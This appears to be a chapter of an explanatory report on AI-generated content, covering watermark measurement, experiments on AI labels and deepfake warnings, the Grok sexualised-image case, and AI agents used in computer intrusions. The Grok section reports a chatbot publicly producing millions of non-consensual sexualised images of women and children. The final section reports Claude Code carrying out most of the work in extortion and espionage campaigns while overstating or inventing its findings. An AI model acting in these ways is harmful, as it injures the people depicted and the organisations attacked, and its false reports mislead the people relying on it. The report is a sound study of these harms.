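### Measuring AI text on a whole platform

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, propose pooling on a larger scale. They argue that critics of watermarks have focused on whether a mark can prove that a single item came from AI, the task for which a weak statistical signal is worst suited. A platform could instead measure what share of its content is AI-made, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease without testing each person. It could publish the result, which might make users more cautious, or use it to decide where to change its rules.

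The formula above shows how this might work. In the pool where a tenth of the posts carry the mark, 51 per cent of the words are on the favoured list. That is one percentage point above chance, compared with ten points for fully marked text, so the estimated marked share is 10 per cent. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way with 500 posts, and under a fifth of a point with a million.

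This margin accounts only for random variation. If the watermark raises the share of favoured words in casual posts to 55 per cent instead of 60, the same measurement means that 20 per cent of the posts are marked rather than 10. The AI company could measure the true share on its own output, but the platform would need the company's help to get it.

Susser and colleagues think the method is harder to defeat than detection of single items. Anyone can remove the mark from one post, but removing marks from a large part of a platform's content would take far more work. Ordinary users would also have little reason to remove marks if nobody planned to punish them individually. This argument is weaker for influence campaigns, whose operators have good reason to expect punishment. If the platform used a sudden rise in AI text to decide which accounts to investigate, the operators would benefit from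 removing the mark, even though the published figure would not identify anyone.

Access to data is another obstacle. Researchers need a representative sample of posts, which usually only the platform can provide, and a platform may not want to publish a figure that embarrasses it. A company such as Meta, which runs both the AI and the social network, may want the measurement for its own purposes, but an AI company whose users post the text elsewhere gains little from showing how much of it ends up there. Susser and colleagues expect such companies to resist overall statistics less than labels on individual items, and they suggest that regulators could require the statistics.

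Sharing the detector also risks forgery, because in most current schemes the key that detects the mark can also add it. An operator with a stolen key could flood a discussion with marked text that copies the style of a rival movement's posts, making the genuine posts look automated too. Researchers are working on ways to separate detecting the mark from adding it, but Susser and colleagues doubt that the resulting watermarks will be very robust.

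For propaganda, the biggest problem is text that never had a watermark. Susser and colleagues argue that a few large companies produce so much AI text that watermarking theirs would cover a significant share of the total, leaving only a trace amount of unmarked text from self-hosted models. Checking for watermarks may therefore be good enough for estimating how much AI text a platform carries, but it is a poor way to find covert campaigns, because their operators, like scammers, can choose models that don't add one. The agents that Frenkel and colleagues described ran on freely downloadable Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards switched off. If those models added no watermark, a platform using this method would have counted their posts as human.

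## Openly synthetic propaganda and the effect of AI labels

On 18 October 2025, nearly seven million Americans joined "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump. That evening Trump posted a video of himself in a crown, flying a jet marked "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on protesters, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). Few viewers could have mistaken the 19-second clip for real footage. The Express Tribune's *AI-generated 'King Trump' dumps on ‘No Kings’ protestors from fighter jet* noted that the creator's account name was visible on it. The clip did not depend on hiding AI, because an AI label would have told viewers only what they already knew.

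### What a clip can do when nobody believes it

In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) counted 36 posts with AI content on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted Trump or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and 3 supported his position on an issue.

One use of such material is to mock people. The jet video included real footage that Harry Sisson, a left-wing influencer, had posted from the New York protest, according to Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces*. Viewers therefore saw a real, identifiable person covered in fake excrement, which is humiliating even if no one thinks it happened.

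Openly synthetic propaganda can also attract attention. The president's opponents had brought millions of people onto the streets, and part of the conversation afterwards was about the cartoonish video. Two days after the protests, a reporter asked the Speaker of the House about it, and the Speaker defended it as satire.

Sharing the joke is also a way for supporters to show loyalty, and opponents' outrage may be part of the appeal. The White House's Rapid Response account reposted the video with laughing emojis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*. Being open about using AI also gives the poster an excuse. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that the president can always call the videos a joke, parody or satire.

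An openly fake clip can still spread a false claim. Trump's most widely shared AI post of 2025, as of late October, showed the Democratic politician Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero while a fake Chuck Schumer insulted their party. It repeated, in comic form, the false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to get free healthcare for illegal immigrants. A viewer can know that Schumer never spoke those words and still believe the claim about healthcare. An AI label would not correct that belief, though a fact-check might.

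Some of the president's AI posts were less obvious. In September 2025 he shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote "medbeds", nonexistent beds said to cure diseases. Someone who already believed in medbeds could have taken it for a real announcement, so a label might have helped.

There is experimental evidence that a video can harm its target even when viewers don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a deepfake of a politician saying something wildly out of character. In the American version, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Participants found the deepfakes much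 less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and watching the Pelosi video didn't make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician. Those who already disliked the politician hardly changed their ratings, because these had little room to fall. If the same is true of the president's clips, they probably change few opinions among his followers, most of whom already dislike the targets. The clips may mainly serve to win attention and loyalty, which the experiment did not measure.

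Openly fake videos can also serve honest purposes. *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes comic deepfakes as a possible tool for health campaigns.

### Arguments that persuade under an AI label

Most propaganda is less open than the jet video, so an AI label would tell readers something new. Whether the label should change their minds depends on whether the material is an argument or a recording. Readers can check whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, regardless of who or what wrote it. A recording persuades by being evidence that something happened. If a video of a man confessing is 50 times as likely to exist if he confessed as if he didn't, seeing it should multiply the odds that he confessed by 50. If viewers know that the video was generated with AI, it is about equally likely to exist either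 way, so seeing it should leave the odds about the same.

If people reason well, an AI label should not change how persuasive they find a good argument, but it should stop a fake recording from persuading them at all.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether arguments persuade people less when labeled as AI-written. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

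The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so an effect of more than about two points, a fifth of the average shift, is unlikely.

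Gallegos and colleagues consider the no-label group the best comparison for judging a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label. But 31 per cent of that group guessed that AI had written the message. The group shown a false human label better represents the audience of a propagandist who poses as a human expert. Those readers moved 1.04 points further than readers who saw the AI label, and 1.82 points further once the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label. Neither gap was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.063). Among older participants, the gap was 3.13 points and statistically significant. Hiding the AI may therefore give a propagandist a small advantage, but messages labelled as AI-written keep most of their persuasive effect.

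The experiment has several limits. Gallegos and colleagues recruited the participants in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured readers more than a bare "AI-generated" notice would.

The messages were also factual. An argument that relies on personal experience, like those the invented trauma counsellor made on r/changemyview, can still depend partly on readers not knowing that AI wrote it.

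### Fake recordings as evidence

A label should have its greatest effect on fake recordings. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings about deepfakes in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Some participants in the second and third experiments watched a real recording of an actor performing the same script.

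The table shows, for those two experiments, the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

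A control group in the bribe experiment saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words, and 10.4 per cent of them judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. The unlabelled deepfake raised that share by about 76 percentage points and the deepfake with a specific warning raised it by about 37, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence.

Some participants may have doubted the warning, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a warning before the deepfake and afterwards agreed that the video was fake. Sixty-four of them still judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

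The fictional setting could explain part of this. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what the researchers told and showed them, so some may have treated the video as a clue to the story, whether or not it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and its content therefore probably false, made viewers judge the politician less guilty. The warning explained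 about 13 per cent of the variation in those judgements in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, after allowing for the other factor tested. But people who saw the warning and the video still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video.

In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and that information removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with an unlabelled video of a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves people without an explanation of what happened. If the politician wasn't driving, participants didn't know who was, and they may have preferred a discredited answer to none. A warning might therefore work better with a true account of what happened, though they did not test this.

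Participants in both sets of experiments had nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas the Arup employee was about to transfer millions of dollars. The results are therefore a better guide to propaganda, where viewers form an impression and scroll on, than to payment fraud.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 7,579 Americans in total, that used real cases instead of fictional ones. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI image that had already circulated online. Every kind of label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and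 also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

Taken together, the labels also made people slightly less willing to share the posts, by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on sharing or other engagement. People share things for reasons other than believing them, as the jet video shows.

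The difference in wording is a problem for the concealment hypothesis because the most effective labels both reveal the use of AI and include a warning that the image may mislead. Someone has to judge whether that warning applies to each image.

AI labels had no clear effect on factual arguments and reduced belief in fake images and videos, as the distinction between argument and evidence predicts. But the reduction was much smaller than predicted. A warning that should have made the fake confession worthless as evidence removed only about half its influence.

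*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, found that home-made deepfake videos could plant false memories of invented political scandals, and in some cases reduced reported voting intention by up to 20 per cent. But the videos were not consistently more effective than plain text. A propagandist who expects labels on video could therefore write the same false story by hand and lose little persuasive effect.

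### Claims that readers can't check

People have to trust the writer's knowledge for much of what they read online, such as a post about which foods cause cancer, because it contains neither an argument they can follow nor a recording. Lin and Zhang tested labels on such posts in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, with 433 people in China between March and May 2024. GPT-4 wrote eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked health rumours. The survey software added a red notice to a random selection, stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

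The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false ones. Lin and Zhang give a coefficient of −0.922 for misinformation, which is probably the difference between the label's effects on accurate and false posts. If so, the label made false posts about 0.71 points more credible (0.922 − 0.209), a large change on a five-point scale.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts accurate posts that try to explain something. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. That would push ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale, since the researchers had used a pilot test to select accurate posts rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If so, the label may give a smaller boost, or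 none, to misinformation that people already find convincing.

Other experiments have found that labels reduce belief more evenly. Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that people distrusted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by humans. Readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human involvement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a high-quality probability sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel. It found that a label made a text seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

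The Chinese result is unusual, and Lin and Zhang think that more favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain it. Consistent with this, the boost to false posts about food was smaller among participants with more negative attitudes to AI, though this wasn't true of posts about disease. But in all the experiments, when labels affected trust in claims that readers couldn't check, they reduced trust in true claims.

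Explaining why AI was used might reduce that loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said the images protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money. Even with the privacy explanation, people trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

### Unlabelled fakes gain credibility

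When platforms label some content, people may trust the rest more. Researchers first observed this with fact-checks, where it is known as the implied truth effect. Labelling some false stories as false made people more likely to believe unlabelled ones, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether news posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw posts on which some labels were missing or wrong.

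As lawmakers would hope, labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But compared with the group that saw no labels, people in the two label groups were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. They seem to have used the label as a quick test of whether a claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

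Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on a standard measure of this ability, where zero means no ability, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. This change was tiny and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it does not show that labels do serious harm. But 76 per cent of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, so people may expect much more protection than labels provide.

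Whether AI labels reduce the total number of mistakes people make about false posts depends on how many of those posts carry a label. If a label on one false post prevents as many mistakes as the lack of a label on another causes, labels reduce the total only when more than half of all false posts carry one. Real photographs with false captions will never carry an AI label, because no AI made them. The more people rely on labels, the more propagandists gain by using tools that don't add one.

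### Real footage dismissed as AI

People can also use AI's ability to fake anything as an excuse to reject genuine evidence, and the advantage they gain by doing so is called the *liar's dividend*. On 1 September 2025, a video appeared that showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. An official told *Time* magazine that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Tuquero recounts that the next day Trump said the video was AI and added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

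A claim of fakery can also start a new rumour. In March 2026 social media posts claimed that a video was made with AI and presented this as proof that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He was alive, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating.

The rows for real recordings in the table above show the effect of falsely calling a recording fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly told participants that the real bribe video was a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. The false warning would have helped a guilty man, though most viewers still held the confession against him. The warning had a smaller effect on the influencer's real video. The average guilt rating fell from 2.00 to 1.56 on a scale from −3 to 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.119).

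These experiments are only an indirect test of the liar's dividend. Participants read what looked like a notice from a social media platform, which has no obvious reason to protect a local official. A denial from the official himself would probably be less convincing. But real politicians, unlike Carter, have loyal supporters who want to believe them.

General warnings about deepfakes can help a liar even if nobody makes a false accusation. In the bribe experiment, a reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make people significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four real videos and one deepfake after learning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6 per cent marked just the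 deepfake as fake, and nearly half marked more than one video, so they must have wrongly marked at least one real video.

In theory, reliable labels could reduce the liar's dividend, because a video without a label would be harder to dismiss as fake if nearly all AI content carried one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not find that benefit. Labels on other content made people more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, but no more willing to believe true ones (p = 0.74). Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, add that someone could forge a watermark on authentic material to discredit it.

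A signed record from the camera would be better evidence that footage is genuine than a missing AI mark, because it supports the recording directly. But the person who films a scandal may have an ordinary phone that makes no such record, or may need to remove the record to stay anonymous.

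## Sexualised images of real people: the Grok case

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok's own account published the results, so anyone who saw an image there could tell that AI had made it. The case is close to a natural test of whether disclosing the use of AI prevents this kind of harm, and here disclosure did not prevent it.

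### From a bikini joke to 4.4 million images

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, owned X and made Grok. From that month, any X user could ask Grok's public account to edit pictures. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and the account would post the altered picture publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

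*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is a poor substitute for a statement from the company. On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

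These limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

### How researchers estimated the scale

Three groups analysed images from Grok's account. Conger and colleagues, writing for *The New York Times*, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), looked for people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom appeared to be women.

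| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and applied their share of the sample to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. With a sample this large, chance could change the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

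The definitions matter more than the sampling. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would have qualified, and the total of 3 million images is not a count of abused people. The Guardian reported on a smaller sample that looked at consent, in which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Even if the true share across the platform was much lower, the number of such images would still be very large.

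### Harm that doesn't depend on belief

The signal passed the first three steps of the five-step test. It existed, it stayed with the image in Grok's replies, and it reached both the victims and onlookers. It failed the fourth step because knowing that AI had made the images gave hardly anyone a reason to stop. The users had asked an AI for them, and many viewers had come to see what it would do.

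On 5 January one woman wrote of a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission", and demanded its deletion. Her complaint was about consent, and telling her that the image came from AI would not have helped, since she seems to have been addressing Grok.

The harm from such an image has two parts:

harm = H + q × B

- **H** is the harm done even if every viewer knows the image is fake.
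- **B** is the extra harm done if every viewer believes it.
- **q** is the share of viewers who believe it.

A perfect AI notice would stop viewers from mistaking a sexualised image for a real photo, but it would not reduce the harm the image does when viewers know it is fake. Almost no one mistook the images in Grok's public replies for real photos, so nearly all the harm was of the kind a notice can't prevent.

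Much of H is humiliation. Some of the altered pictures showed women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys, and strangers could view and share them whether or not they believed the scenes were real. The target also learns that other people see her as material for such pictures. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped negotiate the EU's ban on such tools, described their purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people.

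The images can also work as a threat. Users coached each other on prompts, and some replied to women's pictures of themselves by asking Grok to remove the clothing. A woman who finds such a reply has reason to expect another the next time she posts a picture. She can avoid this by no longer posting pictures or by leaving X, but a politician, musician or journalist may need to be visible to do her job. Nobody has counted how many women withdrew from X for this reason.

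Viewers may also think less of the victim, as they did of Nancy Pelosi after a fake speech they found hard to believe. This is only indirect evidence about sexual images, which give viewers less reason to blame the person shown.

The Grok case can't show how much disclosure reduced the harm, because there was no comparison group of similar images with a hidden origin. A nude that a whole school believes is real would be worse for many victims than one posted by a chatbot. People could also copy Grok's images to places where their origin was less obvious. But the case does show that very large-scale harm can happen even when viewers are told that AI was used, and that restricting the tool reduced the number of images when disclosure had not.

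### Blackmail and invented evidence

Some uses of the same tools do depend on people believing the image is real. In sexual blackmail with a synthetic image, the victim knows the image is fake but may pay for fear that family, classmates or an employer will believe it.

Suppose a student being blackmailed would pay $300 to stop her classmates seeing the image even if they all knew it was fake, and $700 more if they would all believe it was real. If she expects half of them to believe it, stopping it is worth 300 + 0.5 × 700 = $650 to her, so she might pay a blackmailer $500. A notice on every copy that convinced everyone the image was AI-generated would reduce that value to $300, so she would refuse to pay $500 but might still pay $200. In principle, then, this kind of blackmail depends partly on hiding that AI was used.

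Current signals that an image is AI-generated would prevent little of this blackmail. The blackmailer chooses what the victim's classmates receive, and can use a tool that adds no mark or send a screenshot instead of the original file. Blackmailers can also trick people into sending real intimate pictures, as they did before image generators existed. AI saves them that work and lets them threaten people who have never taken such a picture.

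Invented evidence of an affair or a crime depends much more on hiding the use of AI. If someone sends a woman a picture of her husband in bed with a colleague, most of the harm comes from her believing it. A notice that AI made the picture would remove most of its value as evidence, but she might still be suspicious, since viewers warned about the faked bribery confession still gave it some weight. Even without a notice, she can ask her husband where he was.

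### Clearing a victim's name and tracing the tool

A provenance signal that comes too late to prevent harm can still help the victim. A pupil who can prove that a nude is synthetic doesn't have to persuade her head teacher that she never posed for it, and the school can concentrate on finding who made it. In the formula above, the proof lowers q for the people whose opinion matters most to her. She would need access to a detector, or someone willing to run one for her.

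A check that misses a fake could hurt the woman it depicts, because people who rely on marks may take an unmarked fake for a real photograph. People whose real intimate pictures have leaked can now say that the pictures are AI, and reliable marks would also remove that defence. The claim is a lie, but it is one of the few uses of the liar's dividend that protect someone who has done nothing wrong.

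A signal can also show which company's tool made an image. Grok's public account showed this without any watermark. Researchers could count the images only because the account was public, and victims and governments could easily tell which company to hold responsible.

For images made in private, a durable mark could do the same. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over sexual images that they say Grok users made of them. Abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them, and the results circulated online, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A mark that survived copying would be evidence of which tool was used, but investigators would probably also need the company's records to find the user. In July 2026, xAI itself sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.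 It was the company's first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Finding the child who needs rescue

When investigators find an unfamiliar image of child sexual abuse, they need to know whether it shows a real child who may still be in danger. Realistic synthetic images take up time they could spend helping real children.

Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators have 1,000 unfamiliar images, of which 100 show real abuse and 900 are synthetic. If 600 of the synthetic images carry a mark and none of the real ones do, the investigators can start with the 400 unmarked images. One in four of those shows a real child in danger, compared with one in ten of the full set. Growing honest use of AI makes a mark on email less useful, but it hardly affects marks on these images because the images have almost no honest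 use.

It is dangerous to assume that an image with an AI mark shows no real child. The mark could appear on a picture of an invented child, an altered yearbook photograph of a real girl, or a photograph of real abuse that someone has edited with AI. The girl in the yearbook photograph is also a victim, though the image doesn't show that anyone has physically abused her. An abuser could also run a genuine photograph through a marking tool to make the police think it was synthetic. Investigators can therefore use a mark to decide which images to examine first, but not to close a case.

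### Removal on request

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, even if the image is labelled as AI-made, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The criminal part of the Act still gives concealment a small role, because it covers a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. A caption saying the picture is AI-generated doesn't change how realistic the body looks, so it probably shouldn't be a defence, but someone who published a labelled fake might try to argue that it is.

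Removal reduces both parts of the harm by limiting how far an image spreads, but the victim has to find the image first, and by then others have seen it. The speed at which Grok produced images also makes removal harder. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* estimated that it made about 190 sexualised images a minute, or roughly 547,000 in 48 hours. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible. The Act's removal duty had not yet taken effect, and it probably would not have applied to most of the bikini pictures anyway, because it covers only nudity and sexual acts.

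Britain also wants platforms to act before a victim complains. In September 2026 the regulator Ofcom (2026) told companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### The European ban on the tools

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools themselves. The European Parliament began to push for the ban in mid-January, during the Grok controversy, according to Eunews. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

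The European Union now prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Neither clause exempts content with an AI label or requires that anyone be deceived.

A company breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, give examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The prohibition on use covers people who use AI in their work. It doesn't cover a teenager who alters a classmate's photograph at home, which is a matter for criminal law.

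The ban might still allow much of what Grok's account posted in January. Its recitals exclude realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, which describes many of the bikini images. Lawmakers had reasons for a narrow rule, including protecting freedom of expression and allowing virtual clothes-fitting apps. But the ban may not protect a woman when strangers make images of her in a bikini, covered in fake fluids.

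Enforcement of the EU ban has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short a time to judge the law, though site owners had known the date since July. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the ban as rushed and points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

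Someone who runs an open model on a home computer will be hard to stop under any of these laws. But the Grok images spread because the tool was free, easy to use and part of a large social network, and a regulator can take action against a company that offers such a tool.

### Cases against Musk's companies

Most of the action against Musk's companies concerns missing safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks. Ofcom opened an investigation that month and was still publishing updates on it in October. The European Commission has not finished its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that X's three annual reports under that law never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that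 one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards, instructed Grok to "assume good intent", and made the abuse profitable by restricting image generation to paying users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections and that people who misuse Grok should face prosecution.

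The deception Virginia alleges is about the companies' safeguards. The state says X misled the public in January by announcing that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people, when users could still do this through the app and website.

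## Computer intrusions carried out with AI agents

The women in the Grok case were harmed even though they could see that AI was involved. A computer intrusion may have no human audience, and a server that accepts a stolen password will accept it from a person, a simple script or an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. In the best-documented intrusions of 2025 and 2026, the attackers had little need to hide the AI from their victims, but they had to hide their purpose from the company that supplied the AI.

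### Data theft and extortion

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The ransom notes cited each victim's figures, set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

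The company gave no figure for Claude's share of the work. It said Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take, but later added that people were still closely involved in directing the attacks.

### A state-linked espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a more automated campaign in mid-September 2025. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

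The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second. The share depends on how the work is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, so the AI did over 95 per cent of the work by time, but this measure doesn't reflect the importance of the human's decision to attack.

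Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle looked smaller a year later, when *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out the flaws behind them and attacked, with no human involved at any stage.

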